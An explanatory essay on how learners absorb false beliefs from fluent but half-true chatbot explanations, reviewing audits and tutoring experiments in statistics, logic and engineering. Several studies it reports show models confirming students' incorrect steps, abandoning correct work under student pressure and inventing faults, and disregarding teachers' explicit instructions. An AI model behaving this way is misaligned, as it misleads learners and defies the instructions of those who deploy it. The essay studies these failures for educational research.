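# Learning falsehoods from fluent AI explanations, and what it costs to unlearn them

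## What a half-true explanation is and what unlearning it involves

Many people now study with the help of chatbots built on large language models, systems that learn patterns from very large collections of text and use them to write new text. A student can ask such a chatbot to explain a term, work through a problem or comment on an answer, and the reply usually comes in clear, orderly prose. Some replies are half-true explanations, in which correct statements stand beside at least one false statement, rule or inference. A learner who accepts the whole of one learns something real and picks up a false belief along with it. Researchers in education, psychology and human-computer interaction study how often this happens, whether learners notice, and what it takes for a person to give the false belief up, which is the sense of "unlearning" that matters here. (Computer scientists use the same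 word for removing data from a trained model, a different subject.)

### A worked example

Suppose a student in a first statistics course asks a chatbot how to describe the typical value of a variable, and gets this reply:

> Variables come in two kinds. Numerical variables, such as income or height, are quantities, so you can describe their centre with the mean or the median. Categorical variables, such as eye colour or a health rating from "poor" to "excellent", sort people into groups. Groups have no order, so a categorical variable has no median. You can report the mode, the most common category, instead.

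Most of this is right, but the rule that groups have no order is false. Eye colour is a nominal variable, so its categories have no natural order. A health rating is an ordinal variable, which *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), an open textbook, defines as a categorical variable whose levels have a clear order but an unknown distance between them. That order is enough to find a median, which is the middle answer when the answers are sorted.

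Suppose the student now answers two questions. The first asks for the best measure of centre for the eye colours of 200 people, and the student correctly answers "the mode". The second gives eleven patients' ratings of their own health (four poor, three fair, three good and one excellent) and asks for the median. The student says there isn't one and reports the most common rating, "poor". But the median is "fair", the sixth of the eleven ratings counted from worst to best. A worksheet about eye colours, blood groups and home towns would never reveal the mistake.

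The example is fictional, but *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) reports the same confusion in comments that OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote on a mock statistics exam in Munich, even though the instructors had supplied the correct answers.

### Four kinds of error

The simplest kind of error is a wrong answer. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) reproduces a conversation in which ChatGPT gave the mean of some scores as 11. The student asked whether it was 12.167 instead, ChatGPT corrected the figure, and the student moved on to the next question. The correction took only one turn because the student had another number to compare with ChatGPT's.

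A right answer can also rest on a false reason. According to one of the GPT-4 comments from Munich, Spearman's rank correlation, a measure of how closely two rankings agree, was the wrong choice because it relates two continuous variables. If the question is about eye colour and home town, rejecting Spearman is correct and the student gets the mark. But the reason is false, because Spearman needs only ranks. A student who believes it will also reject Spearman for two sets of health ratings, where it would be a sound choice. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes similar errors in data analysis, in which the code computes a correct result but the chatbot then makes a false claim about it. Checking only the number would not reveal the error.

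A half-true explanation can also be a true statement applied too broadly. Introductory textbooks often teach that when a distribution has a long tail on the right, the mean lies to the right of the median. von Hippel (2005) showed that this often fails for discrete variables, which take separate values such as whole numbers. The Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of events, always has a long right tail, yet for more than 30% of its possible settings the mean is below the median. With a mean of 0.75, about 47% of the distribution is at zero, 35% at one and 17% above one, so the median is 1 and the mean is to its left. The usual formula for skew cubes each value's distance from the mean, so a few large values can make the skew positive even when many small values keep the mean below the median. The rule is still a decent guide for many smooth, single-peaked distributions, but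 most textbooks that give it leave out its limits.

An explanation can mislead by omission even when every sentence in it is true. Chatbots that analyse data sometimes don't mention steps such as filters, according to *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*. For example, a chatbot might drop every parcel that never arrived and report an average delivery time of three days without mentioning the exclusion. The figure is correct for the parcels it covers, but the reader may wrongly infer that customers can expect their parcels in about three days.

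False reasons, stretched rules and omissions are harder to notice than a wrong answer because people mostly catch errors by comparing an answer with their own calculation, an answer key or what they already know about the subject. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) studied learners who used a statistics chatbot with errors deliberately planted in its answers. Some participants checked an answer only if it clashed with what they already believed, as Tiffany Li explains in Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). A wrong mean clashes with the learner's own calculation. But a false reason behind a right answer doesn't conflict with the answer key, a stretched rule fits every example from the range where it holds, and an omission leaves no sentence to object to. This may also explain a finding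 that *Beyond Correctness* (2025) cites from earlier work, that students have particular trouble detecting feedback that marks a wrong answer as correct.

The difference is a matter of degree, since a beginner who has no number of their own to compare with the chatbot's may well accept a plainly wrong mean too.

### Fluency, misconceptions, detection and learning gain

Fluency is how easily a reader can follow a text, whether or not it is true. Muddled writing can put a reader on guard, but chatbots seldom write that way. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that most public chatbots give confident and eloquent answers by default, even when they hallucinate, that is, produce false content as if it were fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI, gives an example. A language model was told to give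 the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai only if it knew it. In three separate attempts, it gave three different dates, all of them wrong.

A misconception is a false belief that a person uses to reason about new cases. The rule about medians is worse than a false belief about a birthday, which is a single false fact, because the student will apply the rule to every rating scale they meet, as readily as they would a true one. In *Verification Learning Theory*, Trattner (2026) makes a similar distinction for true beliefs. Someone who remembers that a certain sports drink works has stored an answer, while someone who has learned to ask whether a trial studied the people the claim is about has learned a rule they can use on any topic.

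Detection means noticing that a particular statement is wrong. Researchers measure it through error reports, accuracy ratings or rejected answers, and the choice of measure affects what counts as detection. In the study of the statistics chatbot, participants could press a button under any reply to report a problem and earned a small bonus for doing so, but a doubt they didn't report would not have counted. *Who Thinks First?* (2026), an experiment with 398 participants, scored noticing a flaw separately from knowing what was wrong. People who had used a standard chatbot correctly classified 78% of the flaws they had noticed, but only 38% of all the flaws in front of them, which implies that they missed about half outright. Researchers call it overreliance when a learner fails to detect an error and accepts the answer.

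Learning gain is the score on a test after learning minus the score on a test before it. It measures overall improvement and can completely hide a new misconception. Suppose the student from the worked example gets four of ten test questions right before reading the explanation, including a lucky answer about a rating scale. Afterwards, the student gets eight right but misses both questions on rating scales. The gain is four points, but the total score doesn't show that the student lost a correct answer and learned a false rule from the explanation.

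### With the AI and without it

When people can use a chatbot during a test, their scores reflect the combined performance of the person and the chatbot. An unassisted test, taken without the AI, measures what the person has retained. Scores with the chatbot can be higher or lower than unassisted scores. A student who still believes the false rule might copy the chatbot's correct answer to the question about the eleven patients. A chatbot's error might also lead a student to give a wrong answer to a question they would have answered correctly alone.

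Trattner calls a task copyable if a person can complete it correctly by repeating the assistant's right answer, and notes that performance during practice is in general a poor guide to learning. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this clearly because the AI in the experiment was never wrong. Its 124 participants used logical clues to arrange six objects in order, first alone, then in most cases with the option of accepting a small penalty to reveal an object's position, then alone again. The researchers used the middle phase to predict each person's final speed, in correctly placed objects per minute. On average, the prediction was 0.22 too high for people who had asked for help and 0.15 too low for those who had not. Participants chose whether to ask, so part of this gap may reflect existing differences between the two groups.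 Still, the direction is what one would expect if some of the performance in the middle phase came from the assistant rather than the participants' own skill.

A poor score on an unassisted test therefore has at least two possible causes. The learner may have skipped the practice or may have practised with something false. KQED covered a mathematics experiment in which both were possible. Students who had practised with an AI tutor did no better on a later test than students who had worked alone. The researchers attributed this to students using the chatbot as a crutch, often by asking for answers, but the chatbot also solved only about half of the problems correctly. To tell the causes apart, a test needs questions on which the false rule and the true one lead to different answers.

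### Right answers from an invented rule

The everyday worry is that a learner may reach correct answers using a rule that the chatbot made up, or one that holds only some of the time, and find out much later, if at all. This can happen without a chatbot. *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) describes a twelve-year-old who had worked since second grade through a self-study programme in which pupils advanced by scoring at least 80% on short tests. Benny was ahead of most of his class, and his teacher counted him among her best pupils. In interviews, Erlwanger found that Benny placed the decimal point in an answer by counting the digits after the point in the numbers he started from. This works for multiplication, where it correctly gave him .35, but he also used it for addition, so .3 + .4 became .07. He converted fractions to decimals by adding the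 numerator and denominator, so 2/10 became 1.2.

Benny's case shows that a bright pupil can hold rules like his for a long time, pass tests with them and feel sure of them. He put his rules together himself, from exercises and an answer key, so his case is not evidence of how often chatbots teach such rules.

### The four steps of unlearning

To give up a false belief, a person has to notice it, find out what else depends on it, replace it and check the replacement. The cost of unlearning is the time and effort this takes.

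In the worked example, noticing means the student realizes that the sentence about groups having no order is false. A low mark on the question about the patients might prompt this, but the student might equally put the mark down to a careless slip and keep believing the rule.

The next step is to trace the conclusions the student drew from the false part. The student may already have described several surveys by their modes, decided that rating scales have no quartiles, and ruled out Spearman for ratings. Each of these conclusions stays in place until someone goes back to it. Benny had also correctly seen that one number can be written in several ways, and from this he concluded that his own answers were right "no matter what the key says". That belief protected all his other rules, because he could blame the key whenever an answer was marked wrong.

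The student needs another rule for categorical variables, because someone who knows only that "categorical variables have no median" is false still can't decide what to do with the next variable. A usable replacement is to report a median only if the categories have an order. The labelling test in *Loss Data Analytics* helps with doubtful cases. If a variable is nominal, swapping the number codes for its categories should leave the analysis unchanged.

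The check has to use a case where the old rule and the new one give different answers. Trattner proposes a suitable type of question, the flip task, which lists several changes to a situation and asks which of them would change the correct response. For the median, a flip task could start with a survey of eye colour and offer three changes: doubling the sample, coding the colours from 1 to 4, or asking about level of education instead. Only asking about education makes a median possible, and a student who has merely memorised "use the mode for eye colour" cannot work that out.

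The timing of the check also matters. Erlwanger gave Benny remedial lessons that stressed understanding, and by the end he appeared to know what he was doing. Five weeks later, Benny could correctly write 29/10 as 2.9 and 8/100 as .08, but he had kept his old rule for adding decimals alongside the new material. He again said that .3 + .4 was .07, while maintaining that 3/10 + 4/10 was .7, and saw no conflict because the second sum had no decimals in it.

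### Whether learners cope anyway

A fair amount supports the opposing view that every source contains errors and learners have always managed. The rule about means and medians came from respected textbooks, Benny's trouble came from printed worksheets, and the student with the wrong mean corrected ChatGPT in one line. Herklotz and colleagues add that a student who confidently notices an error may learn more from the extra time spent on the question. They also point out that in a course of several hundred students, the realistic alternative to a chatbot's imperfect comments is no individual comments.

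Much of the coping, though, depends on things that a learner alone with a chatbot may lack. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) notes that teaching staff also make mistakes, but can later check what they said or ask the course instructor without waiting for a student to object. It adds that a chatbot's errors are especially hard to detect for learners who are already confused, and those are the people most likely to ask for an explanation. Even with reading materials and the internet to check against, most participants in the study by Li and colleagues struggled to find the chatbot's errors.

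## Errors found in real AI explanations

Researchers measure how often chatbots give false explanations by checking their answers against correct solutions. In an early audit, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) pasted problems from algebra and statistics textbooks into ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and treated each reply as a hint for learners (*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*). ChatGPT wrote worked solutions without special instructions, but its hints failed quality checks on 32% of the problems.

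Pardos and Bhandari then tried self-consistency, which means asking the same question many times and keeping the most common final answer. They gave ChatGPT each problem ten times and broke ties at random. KQED's *Researchers Combat AI Hallucinations in Math* reports that the error rate fell from 25% to zero in elementary algebra, from 47% to 2% in intermediate algebra and from 27% to 2% in college algebra. In statistics it fell only from 29% to 13%. Each rate comes from a single topic (in statistics, independent and mutually exclusive events), so it is only a rough guide to the whole subject.

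Taking the most common answer from repeated samples removes mistakes that vary from one response to the next, but not mistakes that recur. Suppose ChatGPT gives only two different answers to a problem. If each response has a 70% chance of being right, the most common of ten answers will be right about 90% of the time. If each response has only a 30% chance, the most common answer will be right about 10% of the time, which is worse than a single response. The statistics problems that stayed wrong were those on which a wrong answer came up at least as often as the right one. A student who asked ChatGPT the same question again as a check would often have got the same mistake.

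The vote also looks only at final answers, so it can't remove a false reason that leads to a right one.

### Errors in feedback on students' work

False reasons also appeared in the Munich exam feedback that Herklotz and colleagues studied. In January 2024, 70 students took the mock exam, and GPT-4 wrote 2,389 comments on their answers to 38 exercises. One researcher, who also grades the real exam, read every comment, and a second checked those the first had flagged. They found errors in 167 comments, or 7%. They counted anything that might confuse a first-semester student, so the total includes slips such as English words in German sentences. The average student received about 34 comments, of which two or three contained an error.

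About 11% of the comments on students' wrong answers contained an error, compared with fewer than 3% of the comments on right answers.

Thirty of the faulty comments concerned a formula for predicting what a household spends on holidays. One variable in the formula was 1 for a household with children and 0 for a household without, but GPT-4 treated it as the number of children. One comment entered a 2 and printed this calculation:

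> 259.02195 + 0.27891 · 2700 − 66.71902 · 2 = 945.3599

The left side comes to 878.64. The printed result is what the formula gives with the correct value, 1, so GPT-4 probably took that result from the instructors' solution and attached it to the wrong working. A student who didn't redo the sum might learn to enter the number of children. In another 14 comments, GPT-4 gave one formula for chi-squared, a measure of association between two categorical variables, but described the steps of a different method.

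Herklotz and colleagues divide the errors by their likely effect on students. Some are easy to notice and mostly cause frustration. For example, ten students wrote that holiday spending rises by 0.3021 euros for each extra euro of income, and GPT-4 marked them wrong because the model solution said "30 cents". In 34 other comments, GPT-4 used the wrong table from the exam. Other errors are harder to notice because they introduce a wrong concept in a convincing explanation, such as the eight comments that confused ordinal with nominal variables. The division is plausible, but it is the researchers' judgement and was not tested on students. They concede that even the comment about cents could mislead a student who was unsure of the answer.

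A mistaken comment does the most harm when it confirms a mistake the student has already made. Yasir, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest*, measured how often language models do this in propositional logic, where students prove a conclusion by applying fixed rules to given statements. This subject has the advantage that a computer can list every valid next step in a proof, so there is no dispute about whether a step is right. The researchers took 516 unfinished proofs from the records of a university course and had seven models play the student and propose a next step. The models then gave feedback on the steps, with varying amounts of information about the correct solution, which produced 10,836 pairs of a step and a comment.

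The models almost always recognised the best possible step but did much worse on incorrect ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro labelled 71% of incorrect steps as valid, GPT-4.1 labelled 29%, and Llama 3.3 only 6%. Llama 3.3 also rejected 91% of valid steps that weren't the most direct, so its low figure mostly reflects a tendency to reject steps.

One example shows how such feedback can teach a false rule. The simulated student claimed that the contrapositive of "if not B, then not N" was "if B, then not N". This is like concluding from "anyone without a ticket doesn't get in" that anyone with a ticket doesn't get in either. The correct contrapositive is "anyone who gets in has a ticket". The model giving feedback had the full correct next step, yet it praised the student for recognising the contrapositive. Across the benchmark, extra information about the solution made almost no difference to how well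 the models judged a step.

These rates probably overstate the problem for a student today. All seven models are older, and each gave feedback on steps it had written itself. A model that wrongly accepts a step when writing it may well accept it again when reviewing it, but a student's mistakes might be easier for it to catch.

### Errors in current chatbots

*EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examines newer models in ordinary use. The researchers collected 1,726 conversations with 217 chatbots that higher-education teachers had set up by writing plain-language instructions. They analyzed the 900 conversations that the intended users, mostly students, had with 35 of these chatbots between February 2025 and July 2026. When they exported the data, most of the 35 ran on Claude models, nearly always Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the rest ran on GPT models.

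Incorrect content appeared in 10.1% of the conversations. In 53.8%, the chatbots skipped a step the teacher had required, and in 16.6% they did something the teacher had explicitly forbidden. Skipping a step doesn't necessarily introduce an error, but it can make a student's misunderstanding harder to notice. This can happen, for example, if the teacher tells the chatbot to ask what the student has already tried, or to end with a question that checks understanding, and it does neither.

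The 10.1% is a share of whole conversations, typically seven messages long, while the 7% from Munich is a share of single comments, so the two are not directly comparable. The 10.1% also depends on a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which labelled most of the conversations. On a sample of 45 conversations that two researchers had labelled by hand, its labels closely matched theirs across all 29 types of failure. But if about a tenth of conversations contain incorrect content, only four or five of those 45 would have contained any. That is too few to show how well the model detects false statements, and it would be most likely to miss a subtle false reason.

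To try to reduce these errors, Liu and colleagues added general instructions to ten of the chatbots, including one to check calculations and keep claims within the available evidence. They randomly assigned 200 college students to use either the original or the modified version. Incorrect content fell from 10.3% to 2.1% of conversations, but the share in which the chatbot gave away a full solution before the student had tried the problem rose from 6.0% to 9.8%. The participants role-played a chatbot's intended users for a few minutes, so the effect on students doing their own coursework could differ.

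The most recent results come from *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026), which tested thirteen models on 200 problems about trusses, frameworks of straight bars like those in some bridges. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 97% of them and the weakest, GPT-5.6 Luna, solved 64.5%. At those rates, a student who asked for help with 34 truss problems, the number of comments the average student received in Munich, would get about one wrong solution from the best model and about twelve from the weakest. In an earlier evaluation, GPT-4 correctly answered only 14% of a set of exam questions in statics, the branch of mechanics that covers trusses.

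Models have also become better at finding mistakes in students' work, though it is hard to say by how much. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, asked six models to find the first wrong step in a solution. Even when given a correct solution for comparison, GPT-4o found that step in only 64% of school-level word problems and 44% of harder mathematics problems. All thirteen models in the truss study found at least 90% of the errors the researchers had inserted. But these errors were almost always in the first or second step, which made them easier to locate, and the solutions were neatly typed and numbered.

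The models differed most when a student doubted correct work. Apostolakis and colleagues gave each model a correct solution and a message from the student insisting it was wrong because friends, the professor and the answer key all disagreed with it. Gemini 4 Argon rejected the correct solution in 1.6% of the problems it had solved itself, and GLM-5.3-Flash did so in 50%. The researchers didn't also ask a neutral question about the same work, so some of these rejections might have happened without the pressure. A model that rejects correct work usually has to invent a fault in it, which can leave the student with a false explanation of a problem that both had solved correctly.

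Apostolakis and colleagues scored the models' answers, their verdicts on the student's work and the step they named, but not the explanations written for the student, so none of these percentages is an error rate for the explanations. As the researchers point out, a model can name the right step and still give the wrong reason.

It's also unclear whether errors become harder to notice as they become rarer. They might, because a student who has received thirty correct solutions in a row has less reason to check the next one, and a method like repeated sampling leaves the mistakes that the AI repeats when asked again. But learning from those thirty solutions may also help the student spot a bad one. To separate these effects, researchers would have to vary how often errors occur and record how many the learners catch, which none of these audits did. Apostolakis and colleagues report that 84.2%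 of statics students surveyed at Boston University in spring 2026 agreed that they could tell whether an AI-generated solution was correct, but the question measured their confidence rather than their ability.

### Whether anyone believed the errors

Auditing a text for false statements doesn't show whether readers believed them. Pardos and Bhandari tested their hints on 274 adults but removed the incorrect ones first, so the learning gains they report don't measure the effect of errors. The logic study couldn't measure that effect either, because its students were simulated and had no beliefs to change.

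The feedback in Munich went to real students, and 93% of those surveyed about it found it useful. Students could reply to any comment and discuss it with the chatbot, but very few did. The rest may have missed the errors, or noticed them and moved on. Researchers can distinguish these cases by planting errors and then questioning the learners, and the results of such experiments suggest that many errors go unnoticed.

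Knowing the subject helps people recognize these errors. Khan Academy's chatbot, Khanmigo, marked a correct answer wrong when Jill Barshay, who wrote the KQED article, solved an algebra problem about negative exponents. She was sure of her answer and typed it in three times before the chatbot accepted it. A less confident student might have changed the answer after the first reply.

Occasionally a conversation shows what someone came to believe. In *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?*, Rahe and Maalej (2025) observed 37 students in an introductory course at the University of Hamburg working on a Java exercise with optional help from GPT-3.5. The students had to find a method that failed to check whether an object existed and write code that made it crash. The researchers deliberately chose a task that GPT-3.5 handled badly, and only 7 of the 80 solutions it generated for this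 part were correct. Most students managed anyway, and 62% completed the whole exercise.

One participant asked GPT-3.5 for a solution several times, and each attempt failed. Eventually the chatbot claimed that the code in the exercise had no fault. The participant concluded that the researchers had set an impossible task as some kind of psychological trick, and ended the session.

In this case, a false explanation led the student to distrust the exercise and the people who had set it, and took away the reason to keep looking for the error. Rahe and Maalej know this only because the student typed these suspicions into the chat. Other participants received replies that contradicted the automatic test of their code, including an assurance that a solution would work when it had already failed. The researchers don't know whether any of them also left believing that the exercise was at fault.

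## Tutoring experiments with wrong explanations

Researchers measure how errors affect learners by giving some people explanations that contain errors and others correct explanations or none, then comparing how well they do. Three such experiments seem to disagree. In one, a chatbot's errors at least halved the number of problems learners solved. In another, people who found an error in every piece of feedback still learned more than people who got no feedback. In the third, people learned less from wrong explanations than from correct ones, but more than from seeing only the answer. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the errors, tests and comparison groups.

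### A statistics chatbot with planted errors

In the experiment by Li and colleagues, 177 college students and adults learned introductory statistics on a website similar to an online course platform. They worked through practice questions and could ask a chatbot for help at any time. For some participants, the chatbot made a specific factual error that the researchers had designed for the topic. Participants could also use an online textbook and search engines, and they earned a small bonus for reporting problems.

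Even so, they had only about a 15% chance of correctly reporting an error, according to Stevens News. Participants who encountered errors solved 25 to 30% of the practice problems on average, while those whose chatbot made no errors solved 60 to 66%. The errors therefore cut the number of problems learners solved by 50 to 62%, depending on which ends of these ranges one compares.

Participants solved these problems with the chatbot still available, so the figures measure the combined performance of the person and the chatbot. A wrong answer counted the same whether the participant had copied it without thinking or had learned a false rule and applied it, but only in the second case is there anything to unlearn. Li and colleagues conclude that undetected errors harmed learning outcomes. This may well be right, but we can't tell from the gap in practice accuracy how much of the harm would last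 without the chatbot.

The undetected errors also lowered participants' self-efficacy, their confidence in their own ability. Some participants assumed the chatbot knew better than they did, especially on new topics. A learner who thinks this way and then gets stuck may blame themselves.

The 15% probably understates how many errors people noticed. Even if every correct report led to a correct answer, participants must have solved another 10 to 15% of the affected problems without reporting anything. Some may have noticed the error but not pressed the button, while others may have ignored the reply or found the answer in the textbook. Even if they noticed the error in all of these cases, participants would have noticed fewer than a third of the errors, not counting anyone who noticed an error and still got the problem wrong.

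The study was a quasi-experiment, so the researchers could not rely on random assignment alone to make the groups comparable. Participants also chose when to ask the chatbot, so those who saw the most errors may have been those who needed the most help. Li and colleagues used statistical methods for estimating cause and effect to deal with such differences. Any remaining differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of at least 30 percentage points.

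### Feedback with an error in every message

Pardos and Bhandari removed the incorrect hints before testing ChatGPT's hints on learners, but they later helped run an experiment that kept the errors in. *When LLMs Hallucinate* (Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) reported on 252 learners who worked on twelve mathematics problems in an online tutoring system. The researchers randomly assigned each learner to one of four groups, which received correct feedback written by a language model, feedback with errors in half of the messages, feedback with an error in every message, or no feedback.

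Each "all-wrong" message contained a hallucinated error, but such a message can still set up the right equation or remind the learner of a useful formula. Many of the messages were therefore probably half-true explanations.

The researchers measured learning gain by asking the same two questions before and after each lesson. The accurate group and the all-wrong group both gained significantly more than the no-feedback group. The all-wrong group also spent significantly more time on the problems and reported more confusion.

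Steinbach and colleagues suggest that the all-wrong group learned because they noticed the inaccuracies, spent longer on the feedback and thought about it more deeply. Learners rated the feedback as less accurate the more errors it contained, which supports the claim that they noticed the inaccuracies. But the researchers assigned the errors at random and not the extra time, so they can't tell whether the time caused the learning. The extra time may not even reflect deeper thought, since a confused person may just reread the same sentence. The all-wrong group may also have learned from the correct parts of the messages, which the no-feedback group never saw.

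The half-wrong group did not gain significantly more than the no-feedback group. It is tempting to conclude that half-wrong feedback is worse than feedback that is always wrong, but this doesn't follow. An invented example shows why. Suppose each group had 63 learners and individual gains had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The difference between two groups would then have to be more than about 10.5 points to count as statistically significant. Now suppose the average gains were these:

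- no feedback: 2 points
- half-wrong feedback: 11 points
- all-wrong feedback: 13 points

The all-wrong group led the no-feedback group by 11 points, a significant difference, while the half-wrong group's 9-point lead was not significant. But the all-wrong and half-wrong groups differed by only 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 points in favour of half-wrong feedback to 12.5 points in favour of all-wrong feedback, so the data hardly show which was better.

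Showing that half-wrong feedback is worse would require comparing the half-wrong group directly with another group that received feedback. In their abstract, Steinbach and colleagues report differences in learning gain only against the no-feedback group. For the same reason, the good result for the all-wrong group doesn't show that errors are harmless. In the invented example, correct feedback could produce a gain ten points larger than all-wrong feedback does, and the difference might still not be statistically significant.

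A mixture of correct and faulty messages could still plausibly be harder to learn from, because a learner who sees only faulty messages can decide to distrust all of them, while one who sees a mixture has to judge each message separately. Testing this hypothesis would require another experiment.

The abstract also contains two incompatible statements about how useful learners found the feedback: that the all-wrong group rated it more useful than the accurate and half-wrong groups did, and that perceived usefulness fell as errors increased. Steinbach and colleagues use the second statement to argue that learners' impressions are a poor guide to what they have learned. That argument loses its basis if the first statement is correct, so the ratings can't support a conclusion either way.

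### Incorrect explanations from GPT-4

*Math Education with Large Language Models* (Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, first posted in 2023 and published in a conference volume in 2025) had participants practise high-school-level mathematics problems with different kinds of help, then answer new but similar questions with no help. The unassisted test makes the results easier to interpret.

In the first experiment, Kumar and colleagues showed all 1,200 participants the correct answers to the practice problems and showed some of them an explanation from GPT-4 too. Some participants had to try each problem before seeing the answer, while others saw the answer first. Those who saw explanations did better on the test. The benefit was largest for people who had tried the problem first, but it also appeared among people who saw the explanation before trying.

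According to the researchers' analysis, participants did better because they adopted the strategies in the explanations. In a talk about the experiment, Jake Hofman, one of the researchers, described a problem that left out one of its numbers. GPT-4 without special instructions offered a correct but obscure formula. When instructed to act like a human tutor, it suggested choosing a value for the missing number and working from there, a method that people can easily reuse.

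In the second experiment, some participants saw GPT-4 explanations with arithmetic errors and incorrect final answers. Their learning gains fell between those of people who saw only correct answers and people who saw correct explanations. Kumar and colleagues conclude that certain types of errors may do less harm than people had thought.

The following problem, which is not from the experiment, shows how an explanation with a wrong answer can teach more than the right answer. A shop raises a price by 20% and then cuts the new price by 20%. How does the final price compare with the original?

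> Raising a price of 100 by 20% gives 120. The 20% cut is then 22, since that is 20% of 120. This leaves a final price of 98, which is 2% lower than the original.

The arithmetic is wrong, because 20% of 120 is 24 and the final price is 96. But the method is sound. If the test asks about a rise of 10% followed by a cut of 10%, a learner who uses the method and calculates correctly will go from 100 to 110 to 99 and find that the price is 1% lower. A learner who saw only "4% lower" during practice knows the answer to the first problem but may not know how to solve the second.

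An explanation could also wrongly state that equal percentage rises and cuts cancel out. A learner who believes this will answer "no change" to both questions, however carefully they calculate. The result from Kumar and colleagues gives little reassurance about such errors.

In the first experiment, learners saw the correct answer along with the explanation. It's unclear from the abstract whether this was also true for the incorrect explanations in the second. If learners saw "98" in the explanation and "4% lower" as the correct answer, the mismatch would have been a sign of an error, and they could have looked for it. If they saw only the faulty explanation, the result is more striking, because the method would have helped them more than a correct answer even with no sign of the mistake.

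### Why the results differ

The three experiments are easier to reconcile when one looks at what the researchers compared.

| Experiment | Wrong explanations against correct ones | Wrong explanations against less help | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Much lower practice accuracy | No result | Practice problems, with the chatbot available |
| Steinbach and colleagues | No difference in gain reported | Larger gain than with no feedback, if every message contained an error | The same questions before and after each lesson |
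| Kumar and colleagues | Smaller gain | Larger gain than with the correct answer alone | New but similar questions, without help |

The findings don't contradict each other outright, because a wrong explanation can be worse than a correct one and still better than nothing. Which comparison matters depends on what the learner would otherwise have. Herklotz and colleagues argued that students in a large course would get no individual comments without a chatbot, so the relevant comparison for those students is with the no-feedback group. For a student who could have asked a reliable tutor, the comparison with correct explanations matters more.

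The different comparison groups don't explain why the errors did so much damage in the statistics study, though. One possible reason is that they were harder to notice. Li and colleagues' participants missed most of them, while Steinbach and colleagues' learners gave lower accuracy ratings to feedback with more errors. But the two studies measured detection differently. To report an error, Li and colleagues' participants had to become suspicious without a prompt and identify the faulty reply. Steinbach and colleagues' learners were all prompted to consider accuracy, and they could give a low rating without knowing which step was wrong. Participants in the statistics study might also have seemed better at noticing errors if they had rated the chatbot's accuracy.

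Learners also become suspicious much more easily when every message contains an error, and real chatbots err far less often. Suppose a learner reads twelve comments and each has a 7% chance of containing an error, the rate in the Munich exam feedback. If the errors are independent, there is about a 42% chance that the learner sees none. The learner then has little reason to be on guard when an error does appear. The extra effort that Steinbach and colleagues describe may therefore be rare in ordinary study, even if it explains their result.

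The type of error probably matters more. A learner can recover from an arithmetic slip by using the same method correctly on the next problem, but a false claim about a concept will produce more wrong answers. The errors in the statistics study were factual errors about the topic participants were learning, and the researchers measured accuracy on the related practice problems. Those in Kumar and colleagues' study were arithmetic errors and wrong final answers. This difference in error type fits the results well, but no one has shown that it caused them, because neither team compared both types under the same conditions. Steinbach and colleagues call for experiments that distinguish between types of error.

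Learners also differed in how easily they could find the right answer. Kumar and colleagues' first experiment showed participants the correct answer, whereas participants in the statistics study could look things up but first had to decide that the chatbot's reply was worth checking.

In another study that Hofman described in the same talk, participants had no such answer in front of them. They had to choose between pairs of cars using either ordinary web search or a search tool based on GPT-3.5. When the tool gave accurate information, participants were about twice as fast with it as with web search, and about equally accurate. When it gave a wrong number, they "basically didn't notice" and often chose the wrong car.

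Trattner also cites three experiments by Gajos and Mamykina in which people judged the nutrients in meals. They learned from a correct explanation that followed their own answer. But when they made a decision and then saw an AI's recommendation and its explanation, they learned no more than people who were only told whether they were right. People may therefore learn less from an explanation when they don't yet know whether the answer it supports is correct. If so, the participants in Kumar and colleagues' first experiment had an advantage, because they knew which answer was right.

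Showing the correct answer exposes an explanation that leads to a wrong answer, but it doesn't expose a false reason for a right answer, such as the one GPT-4 gave for rejecting Spearman's correlation.

The choice of test could explain much of the remaining difference. If people can use the chatbot during the test, a wrong reply can lower their scores even if they don't believe or remember the explanation. Trattner cites an experiment by Shaw and Nave in which people's accuracy rose by about 25 percentage points with correct AI advice and fell by about 15 points with wrong advice. Effects like these can disappear once the advice is removed, or they can leave people with a false belief.

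The tests used in the mathematics experiments could have missed false beliefs too. Steinbach and colleagues repeated the questions from the start of the lesson, which shows whether learners could now answer them but not whether they would apply a false rule elsewhere. Kumar and colleagues used new questions, but similar problems reveal a false rule only if some of them give the learner reason to use it.

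A single experiment could separate most of these explanations. Researchers could randomly assign learners to explanations with either an arithmetic slip or a false rule, and show the correct answer to half of each group. Another group would get correct explanations, and a fourth would get only the correct answers. Everyone would then take a test without the chatbot, with questions on which the false rule and the true one give different results. If the harm depends on the type of error, learners given the false rule should do badly on this test. If it depends on access to the right answer, seeing that answer should remove most of the harm from both types of error.

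### Verification Learning Theory

Steinbach and colleagues suggest that people may learn more when they notice errors. Trattner formally developed a similar idea in October 2026. His Verification Learning Theory aims to explain how people learn to judge claims with an AI's help. The theory has not been tested; Trattner worked out its consequences in a computer simulation but collected no data from people.

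The theory covers practice in which a person sees a claim, some evidence and an AI's verdict on whether the evidence supports the claim. The person gives their own judgement, then reads a correct explanation from a source other than the AI. The explanation includes the rule that decides the case, for example that a finding about trained athletes may not hold for people who don't exercise. The person gets such an explanation after judging each claim, so they always find out whether the AI was right.

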